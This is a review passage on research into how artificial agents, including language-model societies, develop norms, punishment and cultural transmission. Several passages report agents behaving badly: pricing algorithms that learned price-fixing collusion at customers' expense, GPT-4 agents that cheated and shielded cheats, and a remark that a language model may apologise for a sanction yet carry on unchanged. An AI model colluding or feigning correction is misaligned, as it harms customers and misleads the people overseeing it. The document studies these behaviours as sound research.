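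Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when signalling takes no points from members, the harm they suffer from uncertainty about the share of punishers falls to zero as the proportion of silly rules approaches one. In simulated groups of 100 agents where signalling took few points, having many silly rules kept a group together after its members lost confidence without good reason. It also made the group break up sooner when the share of punishers really had fallen too low. The benefit depends on how many points signalling takes. When it took 0.02 points per interaction and *R* was 1, groups with many silly rules broke up quickly, while those with few stayed together.

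The argument assumes that the same people enforce both kinds of rule. If bystanders were strict about feathers but indifferent to theft, their reaction to an odd arrow would reveal nothing about whether they would protect property. The model also treats each member's willingness to punish as fixed, so nobody can decide to become a second-order free rider.

### The berry taboo

Köster and colleagues tested whether silly rules benefit agents that learn everything by trial and error. Eight agents at a time, from a population of 12, walk around a grid for 1,000 steps and eat berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points, but one colour is poisonous. The poison takes effect after 100 steps, and from then on each berry the agent eats is worth only 1 point. An agent that has eaten many berries in the meantime is unlikely to work out which one poisoned it.

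A taboo on the poisonous berry could spare agents from working this out. Human customs can do the same. In parts of Latin America, cooks add ash to maize because it is traditional, and few can explain that the ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a serious disease.

Köster and colleagues trained separate populations under three sets of rules:

- no taboo at all;
- a taboo on the poisonous berry;
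- a taboo on the poisonous berry and on one harmless berry.

An agent that eats a taboo berry changes colour in the eyes of the others, though it cannot see this itself. Any agent can fire a punishing beam, with these effects in points:

| Target of the beam | Punisher | Target | Group as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that broke a taboo | −20 + 35 = +15 | −35 | −20 |
| An agent that did not | −20 | −35 | −55 |

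A successful punishment also removes the offender's mark, so nobody can profit from the same offence twice.

The agents acquired their skills in a fixed order. They first stopped firing at innocent agents, which only lost them points. Next they became better at finding and hitting offenders, and the number of correct punishments rose. They began to leave the taboo berries alone only after punishment had become reliable enough that breaking a taboo was no longer worthwhile. Populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison.

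Populations with two taboos at first committed more offences and punished more often than populations with one. Later in training they ate fewer taboo berries in total, even though twice as many colours were forbidden, and they ate less poison throughout. Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice. The two taboos are alike to an agent that does not yet know about the poison, so it learns how to chase a neighbour that ate a poisonous berry by chasing one that ate a harmless berry. Some populations with one taboo, but none with two, relapsed into firing at innocent agents.

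The harmless taboo raised the group's total reward only for a time, most clearly in the third and fourth tenths of training. Enforcing a pointless rule uses up points, and once the agents had learned to enforce the useful one, the extra practice was worth less. Köster and colleagues expected the benefit to be greater with more agents, more kinds of berry or a slower poison. It tended to be, but irregularly, and it peaked at eight agents, the number in the standard set-up. The explanation does not require the second taboo to be pointless, since a taboo on a second poisonous berry should provide just as much practice. A later version of the work appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022 as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*.

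The environment defines which acts are offences and rewards each correct punishment with almost as much as four healthy berries. An agent that leaves the punishing to others gives up this reward, so second-order free riding does not arise. The experiment therefore tests whether agents can learn to enforce a rule when they are rewarded for it, but not why they would enforce one when doing so reduced their own reward, or where the rule came from. Köster and colleagues describe the missing origin of norms as a clear limitation.

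Anagnou and Salge's tests for a shared regularity lead to a similar conclusion. The agents' avoidance of the poisonous berry depends on their power to punish one another, since this avoidance disappears in populations without a taboo. But similar populations cannot settle on different taboos, because the experimenter has already chosen which berries to forbid.

### Learning what the group disapproves of

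Giving agents a motive of their own can make punishment worthwhile without an outside reward. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes et al., 2018), the agents disliked unequal rewards. In a shared orchard, those that disliked earning less than their neighbours learned to punish agents that took too many apples.

This works only if agents know how much reward the others are getting. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, consider sharing that information impractical for many real systems. A company may want to keep its agents' rewards private, and human drivers cannot broadcast their own. Sanctions are easier to observe, since a self-driving car and a human driver can both honk at someone who cuts in.

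The agents in this experiment share a public record of sanctions. An agent has an opportunity to sanction whenever another is within range of its beam. The record counts firing as disapproval and not firing as approval. Each entry also contains what the agent saw just before it decided.

From this record, each agent trains its own classifier, a neural network that takes an image *c* and estimates the probability Ψ(*c*) that the group would punish what it shows. If *z* is 1 when punishment followed and 0 when it did not, the classifier learns by reducing the average of

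−*z* log Ψ(*c*) − (1 − *z*) log(1 − Ψ(*c*)).

If the classifier gives a 0.9 probability of punishment, for example, this quantity is about 0.1 when punishment follows and 2.3 when it does not.

The agent receives an internal reward in addition to the one from the environment. This reward is α if the agent punishes when Ψ(*c*) is at least 0.5, −β if it punishes when Ψ(*c*) is lower, and zero if it does not punish. In the main experiments, β was twice α.

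Early in training, the agents fire roughly at random, but their classifiers can pick out weak patterns. Punishment is rare, but training gives punished and unpunished cases equal total weight, so a classifier tends to label a behaviour as disapproved if the group punishes it more often than average. Suppose agents happen to fire at grey neighbours 3% of the time and at red ones 1% of the time. The classifiers will label being grey as disapproved, agents will earn the internal reward for firing at grey neighbours, and the gap will grow. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

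The agents faced two dilemmas where cooperation requires a common choice as well as effort. In the first, 16 agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue. Each colour grows faster the larger its share of the patches, so everyone benefits if the group settles on one. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green, and all would rather eat than plant. In the second, agents have to clean a river of one of two kinds of pollution, and no apples grow if they clean both equally. Agents take on the colour of their latest work, and usually turn grey if they have been eating instead. An agent hit by the beam freezes for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards takes away 10 points and removes the agent for another 25 steps.

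Groups with the classifier and the internal reward agreed on a single colour or kind of pollution more often than groups without them, and earned more even after subtracting losses from punishment. The number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the river game, so the improvement came from a change in whom the agents punished. In the berry game, they punished idle agents and those planting a minority colour more than those planting the dominant one, which gave everyone a reason to join the majority.

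Different groups settled on different colours, and some chose blue, which no agent preferred to red or green. These agents thus reproduce the arbitrariness of human norms, which the berry taboo could not. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that the agents may also settle on harmful or unfair norms. This possibility is useful to social scientists trying to explain bad norms but is a risk for engineers.

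Vinitsky and colleagues also changed parts of the design in the river game to find out which ones mattered:

| Change | Effect on the group's reward |
|---|---|
| The classifier keeps learning throughout training | An early peak, then a rapid decline |
| Agents learn only from sanctions they witness themselves | Still better than without the classifier, but worse than with the public record |
| Rewards for correct punishment and penalties for incorrect punishment are equal | Slightly lower, but still better than without the classifier |

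In the standard design, the classifier stops learning after 50 million steps. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that without this limit, a successful norm may undermine itself. Once agents stop free riding, the record contains no new examples of free riders being punished, and the classifier may stop labeling free riding as disapproved. Stray shots at cooperators could also train it to label cooperation as disapproved. A similar problem arose in Axelrod's model when defections became so rare that nothing kept vengefulness high.

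The experimenter no longer writes the list of offences, but still gives the agents knowledge of which acts count as sanctions, the ability to recognise a free rider by its colour, and a motive to punish whatever the group punishes. This motive removes the second-order free rider problem, because an agent that never punishes misses the internal reward for doing so. Vinitsky and colleagues justify including it with evidence that people have such a motive. To test whether the motive could survive without being built in, a researcher could add agents that lack it to a group of agents that have it, and compare their rewards from the environment. If the agents without the motive did better, selection would favour second-order free riders again.

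Agents can learn to punish without such a motive if the punisher benefits directly. Anagnou and Salge cite an experiment by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which pricing algorithms in a simulated market learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to respond to a price cut with a temporary price war. The final prices varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings. A seller in this market punishes a rival that has taken its customers, so it has more to gain from punishing than a bystander would. The norm the algorithms upheld was collusion, which benefits sellers at their customers' expense.

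### Metanorms among language models

Language-model agents start with the knowledge that people punish cheats, and can discuss whether to do so. In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024), seven GPT-4 agents play a version of Axelrod's game set around a test. An honest agent scores about 50 points and a cheat about 80. The scores and the names of the cheats then become public, and the agents take turns to speak. A speaker can spend 20 points to take 90 from another agent. Each agent's prompt gives its boldness and vengefulness on a seven-point scale.

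The paper's abstract reports the emergence of metanorms that punish agents for failing to punish cheating, but the behaviour it describes in detail is almost the reverse. In two of the ten groups of very bold and very vengeful agents, nearly everyone cheated, and agents punished those who punished cheating on the grounds that the punishers were disrupting order. In two others, a cheat retaliated against an honest agent for punishing another cheat. Two groups used no punishment.

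Whether a rule against punishing cheats counts as a metanorm depends on the definition. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, a study of people, uses the word for any informal rule about how to enforce norms, which would include this one. But Axelrod's metanorm was meant to solve the second-order free rider problem, and a rule that protects cheats makes enforcement even less attractive.

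The payoffs may explain the agents' attitude to punishment. In Axelrod's game every defection hurts the other agents, but Horiguchi and colleagues list no such loss for theirs. If all seven agents cheat and nobody punishes, they get about 80 points each instead of 50. Every punishment takes 110 points from the group, so agents who objected to it were protecting the group's total score.

In a second experiment, the two top scorers left two copies each, the next three left one each, and the rest left none. Over 40 generations, boldness and vengefulness fluctuated around middling values. When short written personalities replaced these numbers, cheating remained common in one of five trials and soon vanished in two. The differences between trials resemble the differences in norms between human groups, but five trials are too few to show how often each outcome occurs.

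Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested Boyd and Richerson's moralists with eight agents based on the model Llama 3. The agents eat out in groups of four and split the bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal. The prompt assigns every agent one of four strategies:

- the moralist orders the cheap meal and punishes both defectors and those who fail to punish;
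- the punisher orders the cheap meal and punishes only defectors;
- the easy-going cooperator orders the cheap meal and never punishes, which makes it a second-order free rider;
- the reluctant cooperator orders the expensive meal until somebody punishes it, then cooperates from then on without punishing anyone.

After each meal, an agent compares its score with that of a randomly chosen agent and adopts that agent's strategy with probability

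1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)),

where *d* is how far ahead the other agent is. An agent that is 2 points behind switches 88% of the time, and one with an equal score switches half of the time.

Reluctant cooperators took over when the prompt did not specify how severe punishment was. They died out when punishing took 1 point from the punisher and 3 or 6 from the target, leaving only moralists and punishers. This agrees with Boyd and Richerson's model but is weak evidence about language models. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran each of six conditions only once, for ten meals, and describe the results as preliminary. The agents followed their assigned strategies without error, so the strategies and the copying formula largely determined the outcome, as they would in a conventional simulation. Each population started with only one easy-going cooperator, so its disappearance also shows little.

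By contrast, the agents in Vallinder and Hughes's donation game write their own strategies, and in one version they can spend their own resources to punish others. Anagnou and Salge object to this game, to the experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues and to the naming game because the researchers supply the payoffs. That is also a limitation of laboratory experiments with people, but researchers know a great deal about what people care about outside the laboratory. They know much less about what a language model treats as important when nobody has given it a score to maximise. For example, a purchasing agent may have to get a good deal while also being helpful to the supplier's agent.

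*A theory of appropriateness*, the 2024 paper that defines norms through conventional patterns of sanctioning, proposes an account of behaviour that doesn't depend on a score: people learn what is fitting partly from what their society approves and punishes, and mostly act accordingly. A direct test would be to change what a group sanctions, without changing the agents' instructions or points, and see whether their behaviour followed. The experiments of Horiguchi and Warnakulasuriya and their colleagues cannot provide this test because the prompts set each agent's readiness to punish.

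Some of the evidence Anagnou and Salge discuss comes closer. Bito and colleagues (2026) placed language models in simulated meetings where their peers argued for one side of a question with no correct answer. The models were more likely to vote with their peers when the ballot was open instead of secret, when the vote would count in a performance review, or when they would go on working with the same colleagues. Five of the six models conformed in this way. They adjusted to how others might react even with no points at stake, as the theory would predict.

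However, the peers were only text in a prompt and could not reward or punish anyone. Anagnou and Salge suggest letting the same models interact, then taking away their means of sanctioning to see whether the shared behaviour disappears. They would also compare models before and after the fine-tuning that makes them helpful, to find which stage of training produced the tendency to conform. Researchers would have to record what the agents do as well as what they write, because a language model may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change, then carry on as before.

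## How behaviour and knowledge pass from agent to agent

A norm, skill or story can outlast the members of a group only if newcomers learn it from those already there. Some information is usually lost in transmission, as Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues note in *Machine culture* (2023). They use "machine culture" to mean culture that machines generate or mediate. An image generator adds variation when it designs an avocado-shaped armchair, a chatbot transmits culture when a student learns from it, and a recommender system selects among songs by determining which ones people hear.

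### How accurate copying has to be

Suppose a learner picks up a share *f* of what its predecessor knew and then discovers *d* new things by itself. If the predecessor knew *K* things, the learner will know

*K*(next) = *fK* + *d*.

Over many generations, *K* levels off at *d*/(1 − *f*). With ten discoveries per lifetime, a population levels off at 20 items if it passes on half of its knowledge, 100 if it passes on 90%, and 1,000 if it passes on 99%. A population that copies perfectly but discovers nothing never gets beyond what its first members knew. Accumulation therefore needs both faithful copying and new discoveries, which compete for a learner's time.

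This model treats all knowledge as equally useful. *TerraLingua* adds that a population must keep the changes that help, and refine or recombine them.

Even when a stock of knowledge grows as it passes between agents, one agent with enough time might have built it alone. Boyd and Richerson's standard, behaviour that no individual could have invented alone, is hard to test literally. A practical substitute is to give a single learner as much experience as a whole line of learners had and compare their performance.

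### Following a demonstrator

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), the published version of DeepMind's 2022 work on imitation, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues trained reinforcement-learning agents to copy another player in real time. Their simulated landscape contains hills, obstacles and several spheres. A player gains a point for each sphere it enters in the correct cyclic order and loses one for each wrong sphere. The order changes every episode and works in both directions, so with *n* spheres a random guess is right with probability 2/(*n* − 1)!, or one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five. An agent can find the order by trial and error or by following a player who knows it.

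The training had five ingredients:

- a memory, so that the agent can use what it saw earlier in the episode;
- an expert, which is a scripted bot that knows the order;
- dropout, meaning that the expert disappears at random times and leaves the agent to carry on alone;
- an attention loss, an extra training signal that makes the network predict where the expert is;
- worlds that grow harder at a pace that depends on how well the agent is copying.

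Agents that lacked the memory, the expert or the attention loss never scored. Those without an expert learned to avoid the spheres, because most guesses lose points. The gradual increase in difficulty mattered only in complex landscapes.

To measure transmission, Bhoopchand and colleagues compared the agent's score when the expert stayed for the whole episode (*A*full), when it left halfway (*A*half) and when it never appeared (*A*solo). With *E* as the expert's own score, the measure is

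CT = ½ (*A*full − *A*solo)/*E* + ½ (*A*half − *A*solo)/*E*.

An agent that ignores the expert scores 0. An agent that follows the expert perfectly but earns nothing alone scores 0.75, because it earns *E* when the expert stays throughout and half of *E* when the expert leaves halfway. An agent that also remembers the order scores 1.

In a small, empty world with four spheres, the measure rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow, and then towards 1 as it learned to remember. It then fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to find the order by experiment and no longer needed help. The agent overtook the expert bot, partly because the bot always passed through the centre of each sphere when touching the edge was enough.

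The retention test lasted ten periods of 900 steps, with the expert present only in the first. The agents continued to do well for several periods after it left, although their training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps. An agent trained without dropout could not continue alone. The test also worked with a human demonstrator, but only one person, a member of the research team, was tried. The test does not show whether the agents remembered the order of the spheres or just a path across the landscape.

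A further test, borrowed from cognitive science, relied on both directions round the cycle being correct. In 1,000 trials, every cycle the agent completed went in the direction the expert bot had shown, so the agent must have learned the direction from the bot. The agent also copied the bot when it demonstrated a wrong order, and kept repeating that order after the bot had gone. It had met only near-perfect experts in training, so it had never needed to tell good demonstrations from bad ones.

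Agents given the same training without an expert's demonstrations never learned this task. But the experiment covers only one step of transmission, and the expert's knowledge came from its programmers.

### Several generations of learners

*Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) extended the chain and compared it with a single long-lived learner. Each new agent lives for five trials and shares its world with the best agent of the previous generation. This predecessor is visible 100% of the time in the first trial, then 75%, 50% and 25%, and never in the last. The new agent must therefore learn to act alone, and can then serve as a demonstrator itself.

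The agents had to memorise a sequence of digits, visit goals on a grid in an unknown order, or find a short route between cities whose positions they could not fully observe. In one version of the experiment, all generations used the same trained network and only its short-term memory changed. In the other, each generation was a new network trained from scratch.

Lines of learners did better than single learners in both versions. On the digit task, where each generation trained a new network, the second generation outperformed a single agent that had trained for as long as five generations. On the route task, the line took two generations to outperform such an agent, and later generations improved little further.

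This is the most direct evidence that artificial agents can accumulate culture, but part of the advantage may come from restarting training with a new network. A network that trains for a long time can get stuck on what it learned first. Cook and colleagues found that a single learner also improved when some of its layers were reset, though combining resets with generations worked better than either alone. They also chose the best agent of each generation as the next demonstrator, so the result depends on selection as well as transmission.

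The experiment also shows how copying can hinder discovery. Before the short-term version, the agents practised with a demonstrator that had access to the answer but made some mistakes. On the digit task, a demonstrator that was too accurate led to less accumulation later, which Cook and colleagues attribute to agents relying on it instead of exploring. If the demonstrator made too many mistakes, the agents never learned to copy.

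### Stories passed along a chain

Language-model agents usually pass on text. Psychologists study this kind of transmission in people with a laboratory version of the telephone game, in which each participant retells what the previous one produced. Such chains can amplify weak preferences. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes experiments in which people learned a small artificial language from the previous participant's output. Each learner had only a slight bias against unpredictable variation, yet the variation eventually disappeared.

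Copying can also create structure if each learner sees only part of the language. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* explains that a regular language survives this bottleneck because a learner can reconstruct the missing words from the rest, while arbitrary words get lost. *Searching for Structure* (2024) applies the same method to language models that name groups of coloured shapes. In one of its vocabularies, every word for two objects ends in *-pepi* and every word for three in *-pitite*. No agent had to plan this pattern, though a language model could probably invent a regular vocabulary by itself if asked.

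Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, used stories from five earlier studies of people. They asked a January 2023 version of ChatGPT to summarise a story, gave it the summary to summarise again, and repeated this for three steps, with five chains per study. Some kinds of content survived better than others:

| Content that survived better | Compared with | Estimated advantage, in percentage points |
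|---|---|---|
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that contradict them | 6 |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 |
| Social information, such as an affair | Non-social information, such as the weather | 32 |
| Warnings of possible harm from a product | Other negative or neutral statements | 52 |
| Negative, social or biologically strange parts of invented myths | Other parts | 8 |

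People had shown the same preferences. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that such content became common in the model's training text because people tend to repeat it. Unlike people, however, ChatGPT favoured gossip over other social information.

Retellers also add details, so a chain passes on more than what survives from the original story. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* included these additions in its analysis and had 1,068 people rate the emotions in the retellings. The emotions stayed stable. Both results could be correct if retellers tend to keep negative details but add others that balance them.

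Testing a single step of transmission can miss changes that appear later in a chain. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps, starting from 20 human texts. They asked six models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it, and measured its toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length at each step. In most cases, texts late in the chain differed significantly from those after one step, especially when the instructions left more freedom. In Acerbi and Stubbersfield's chains, most of the change happened at the first step, perhaps because a summary has little room to change once it is short.

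Perez and colleagues describe the drift in terms of attractors, values towards which texts move from different starting points. They fit a straight line that predicts a property at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value.

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain moves the value towards *I*/(1 − *s*), the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − *s*. Suppose *I* is 600 characters and *s* is 0.25. A text of 400 characters grows to 700 after one chain and 775 after two, while a text of 2,000 shrinks to 1,100 and then 875. Both approach the attractor at 800, which has a strength of 0.75.

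Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell close to zero. Texts tended to get shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini. When the models took inspiration from the previous text, Mistral-7B was less toxic than Llama3-8B at the first step, but Llama3-8B was much less toxic by the ninth. A developer who tested only one step would have picked the more toxic model for a long chain.

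The straight line gives a single position even for the two Llama 3 models, whose positivity scores clustered around two separate values. A slope near zero counts as strong attraction, but it shows only that the starting text no longer predicts the result, and the final texts could still vary widely.

Each chain contains one text at a time, so no text can spread at another's expense. The drift towards low toxicity therefore comes from a bias in copying, and a population of agents that inherit one another's strategies could show a similar trend without any selection. The texts also change without accumulation, as the fiftieth may contain only what the first agent could have written.

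### Who shares what with whom

In a group, an agent can combine what it learns from several others. Nisioti, Risi and colleagues studied this in *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024), using Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to make new ones, such as steam from water and fire. The game has 720 elements, and according to *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything.

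Some discoveries require elements from separate lines of development, as when a player needs both scissors and a sheep to make wool. If everyone in a group sees every success, they may all pursue the same line and neglect the others. Earlier studies of people and simpler programs had found that partly connected groups avoid this. Nisioti and colleagues compared two groups of six GPT-3.5 agents. In one group, all six shared their attempts with each other, while in the other, agents worked in pairs and occasionally visited another pair for 50 steps.

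The groups with visits found more elements only when the researchers built in perfect copying, so that each element an agent found immediately appeared in its neighbours' inventories. When agents had to copy by reading about others' attempts, they were slow to use what their neighbours had found, and the two kinds of group did equally well. Agents that combined elements at random also benefited from the visits when they could copy perfectly, so the advantage comes from the game and the network and depends little on the language model.

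In experiments by Nisioti and colleagues, a single GPT-3.5 agent explored no better than chance, while groups with perfect copying did better. But a group of six agents makes six times as many attempts as a single agent. To test whether the group could do something a single agent couldn't, they would have had to give the single agent 1,200 attempts instead of 200.

Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, come closer to a fair comparison. They used ten agents that chose combinations roughly as human players do, and counted the elements that at least one agent discovered in 150 steps. An agent could borrow an element from another for one step, but could keep only the elements it discovered itself. It could receive at most 20 pieces of information per step.

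A language model wrote and repeatedly revised programs that determined what each agent should share. Such a program can use what agents already know, for instance by reporting a failed combination only to agents that have both ingredients and might try it. The best program led to 37% more discoveries than the best of five standard arrangements. One of the five was a group of ten agents that shared nothing but had as many attempts as the agents using the program.

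When Colas and colleagues then kept the timing, amount and recipients of every message but chose its content at random, the advantage disappeared. A network diagram shows only who is connected to whom, so it leaves out much of what makes transmission useful. The comparison with ten isolated agents shows that sharing can help, but one agent with 1,500 steps might do as well, because it could build on all of its own discoveries.

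### Texts that outlive their authors

Agents in *TerraLingua* can learn from others they never met. The world starts with 20 language-model agents on a grid. They need food for energy, can have offspring, and die after at most 100 steps. They remember only a short note from one step to the next, but they can leave texts on the grid, called artifacts, for others to read and edit, even after the author dies. The researchers ran the world for up to 3,000 steps, five times under each set of conditions.

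Agents wrote down where to find food, proposed projects and drew up rules for sharing energy. In one series, notes about first encounters led to project ideas, then to an energy-sharing protocol, and then to a master plan that also used other agents' food maps. Another language model traced how the texts influenced one another. The longest chain of influence averaged 175 texts in the standard world and 102 in a world where food was plentiful and agents had longer memories.

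*TerraLingua* interprets the shorter lines as a sign that agents with plentiful food rarely built on earlier work. However, the lines may be shorter only because these populations lasted 419 steps on average, compared with 1,671 in the standard world. Agents with plentiful food added to their longest line faster, writing a new text about every four steps, while agents in the standard world took nearly ten.

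In another version, agents could write texts but not see existing ones, so lines of descent among the texts were short. Agents also helped one another less. Yet these populations survived for 2,251 steps on average, longer than those that could read. *TerraLingua* suggests that having less to read made decisions easier. Survival varied widely between runs, so the difference is uncertain, but the results give no sign that the accumulated texts helped populations survive.

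A long line of texts is also weak evidence of cumulative culture, because a language model can draft an energy-sharing plan in a single reply, even though no agent lived long enough to write 175 successive versions. *TerraLingua* measures the complexity of texts by features such as vocabulary and sentence structure, which do not show whether a plan works. Only about 0.4% of texts in the standard world received a medium or high score for novelty. Researchers could test whether the texts are useful by placing new agents in an old world, deleting its texts in half of the runs, and comparing how much food the agents find and how long they live.

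### From machines to human players

Professional Go offers clearer evidence of improvement, from outside the laboratory. Brinkmann and colleagues report that the quality of players' decisions, as rated by a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, hardly changed between 1950 and 2016 but rose sharply after AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Players adopted some of AlphaGo's moves and built on what they had learned from it, developing moves unlike either AlphaGo's or those of earlier human players.

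AlphaGo Zero shows that great skill does not require cultural transmission. It surpassed centuries of accumulated human play without seeing any human games. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can quickly find out whether a new idea works. A cook preparing manioc can't quickly tell whether a new method is safe, and so has much more to gain from copying others.

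## Strategies inherited across generations

Copying can preserve selfish habits as easily as useful skills. If new agents learn from the most successful old ones, generosity will last only if generous agents do well. Where partners seldom meet again, how well generous agents do depends on how strangers treat them.

### Help that third parties repay

Tit-for-tat is a form of direct reciprocity, in which each player repays what the other did. Indirect reciprocity means helping someone because a reputation for helping brings help from third parties. Researchers usually study it with the donor game, also called the donation game. In each round, the players form random pairs, and one player in each pair is the donor. The donor can either keep its points or give up *c* points so that the recipient gains a larger amount *b*. Everyone gains in the long run if all donors give, but a player who receives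 help and never gives any does better still.

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) describes the standard model, in which each player has a good or bad reputation. A strategy is a pair of probabilities, the first for helping a recipient with a good reputation and the second for helping one with a bad reputation. A player with (1, 1) helps everybody, one with (0, 0) helps nobody, and one with (1, 0) helps only those with a good reputation.

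The simplest way to keep track of reputations is image scoring. A player's score rises with every gift and falls with every refusal, and donors help anyone whose score is above some threshold. Suppose that everyone follows this rule and one player considers refusing once. The refusal saves *c*. The next time this player needs help, the donor knows about the refusal with probability *q*, and in that case withholds *b*. The expected loss is *qb*, so giving is the better choice when

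*qb* > *c*.

If a gift is worth twice what the donor gives up, donors must know the recipient's record more than half the time. Vallinder and Hughes point out that knowing it is harder in large populations and sparse networks. Gossip can help, though people don't always have a reason to gossip truthfully. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) analyses when public gossip can make helping worthwhile for self-interested language-model agents.

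### Why some refusals must count as good conduct

Image scoring deters players who never give, but not those who give to everyone. While nobody defects, these unconditional givers earn the same as image scorers, so they can become common by chance. They are second-order free riders because they leave others to refuse defectors. Once they are common enough, defectors can profit from them.

Image scoring also gives donors a reason to help unconditionally. Suppose Ann refuses to help Ben for no good reason, and Carl later refuses to help Ann because of it. Carl's refusal lowers his score, so Dora may refuse to help him when they meet. Carl would have done better to help Ann, and if everyone draws this conclusion, no one punishes Ann for refusing Ben.

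Dora can solve this problem by considering whom Carl refused. Vallinder and Hughes cite theoretical work that found eight norms capable of sustaining cooperation when reputations are either good or bad. Under all eight, a player in good standing is expected to refuse someone in bad standing, and keeps a good reputation after doing so. To apply such a norm, Dora needs more than one step of history, because she has to know both what Carl did and what Ann had done before that.

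### Twelve agents, twelve rounds, ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether language-model agents would develop such a norm without anyone programming it in. They gave each of 12 agents 10 units of a resource. For 12 rounds, the agents alternated between donor and recipient. A donor could give up any share of its holdings, and the recipient received twice that amount.

Before deciding how much to give, a donor saw what share the recipient had given to its last partner, what share that partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. Vallinder and Hughes chose this history as the least information that would still allow justified refusal. The agents were told to finish with as many units as possible, but did not know how many rounds there would be, so they could not plan to defect in the last one.

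Vallinder and Hughes write that no agent met the same partner twice, but that is impossible over 12 rounds because each agent had only 11 possible partners. Repeat meetings probably made little difference, because the prompt for each decision did not record how the recipient had treated the donor earlier, and the donor therefore could not reciprocate.

After the last round, the six agents with the most resources went on to the next generation with their strategies unchanged, and six newcomers replaced the rest. Each newcomer read the survivors' strategies and scores, presented as advice from the best-performing half, and had to modify this advice into its own strategy. Recipients in the final round have an unfair advantage, so each generation played twice, with the roles reversed the second time, and the ranking used the average of the two scores.

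The experiment included five runs each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Each run lasted ten generations, and all agents in a run used the same model. The results describe only those three models, which are no longer current.

### From 10 units to 30,720

The best possible outcome is for every donor to give everything. In the first round, each donor hands over 10 units and is left with nothing, while the recipient now has 10 + 20 = 30. In the second round the agents with 30 units are the donors. They give it all away to agents who have nothing, and who then hold 60. From there the holdings double every round. After 12 rounds, half of the agents hold

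30 × 2¹¹ = 61,440 units

and the other half hold none, which makes an average of 30,720.

The same method works if every donor gives only a share *f*. Let *D* be what each donor holds before a round and *R* what each recipient holds. After the round, the recipient has *R* + 2*fD* and will be the next donor, while the donor has (1 − *f*)*D* and will be the next recipient. Repeating this 12 times gives the following averages:

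| Share that every donor gives | Average holdings after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 10% | 19 |
| 25% | 53 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 75% | 3,483 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Gifts compound, so a moderate difference in generosity produces a much larger difference in the score. In the interview on The Cognitive Revolution, the host put Claude's final averages at roughly 3,000 to 5,000 units, Gemini's at a couple of hundred and GPT-4o's at close to zero. The charts in the short version that Vallinder and Hughes published in 2025 run to 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. Claude's score is at most about a sixth of the maximum, but corresponds to agents giving away around three quarters of what they have. Gemini's score is less than a tenth of Claude's, though its agents may have given a little under half.

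### A good start or a bad one

Only Claude's average rose over the generations. GPT-4o's fell in all five runs. Gemini's rose for a while in several runs and then crashed.

Cooperation also failed to develop in two of Claude's five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 44% and 47% in those runs, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society ends in mutual defection if its initial generosity is below some threshold. Five runs are too few to establish this, because the two least generous starts would coincide with the two failures one time in ten even if initial generosity made no difference. The runs do show that identical settings can lead to very different societies.

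Vallinder said in the interview that prompting could make GPT-4o agents more cooperative, but that he never got them to improve from one generation to the next. They gave generously if he told them to, or if he assigned all of them a personality that he thought would favour cooperation. Milder hints, such as a reminder that others may repay cooperation, had surprisingly little effect. He also tried one mixed society, starting with four agents of each model. It scored only slightly better than GPT-4o alone and declined over time, perhaps because the GPT-4o agents at first profited from the others' generosity and the others then became less generous.

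### What the agents inherited

The strategies are short texts, so a reader can work out what they would do. One Claude agent in the first generation planned to give 40% in the first round and then the average of the donations it could see, but never less than 10% or more than 70%. If every agent did this, donations would stay at 40%.

An agent in the tenth generation had a much longer strategy. It would start at 62%, then take a weighted average of the three donations in the chain, with 76% of the weight on the recipient's own, and add 19 percentage points, up to a limit of 89%. If every agent did this, donations would reach the limit by the third round. As punishment, a recipient that had given nothing in its last turn as donor would get 25% instead of 89%.

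However, the same strategy leaves room for a more moderate free rider. If everyone else gives 89%, an agent that gives only 64% still receives the full 89%, because

0.76 × 64 + 0.24 × 89 + 19 = 89.

The agent keeps more for itself and loses nothing, so in a population that used only this strategy, selection would tend to reduce generosity from 89% towards 64%.

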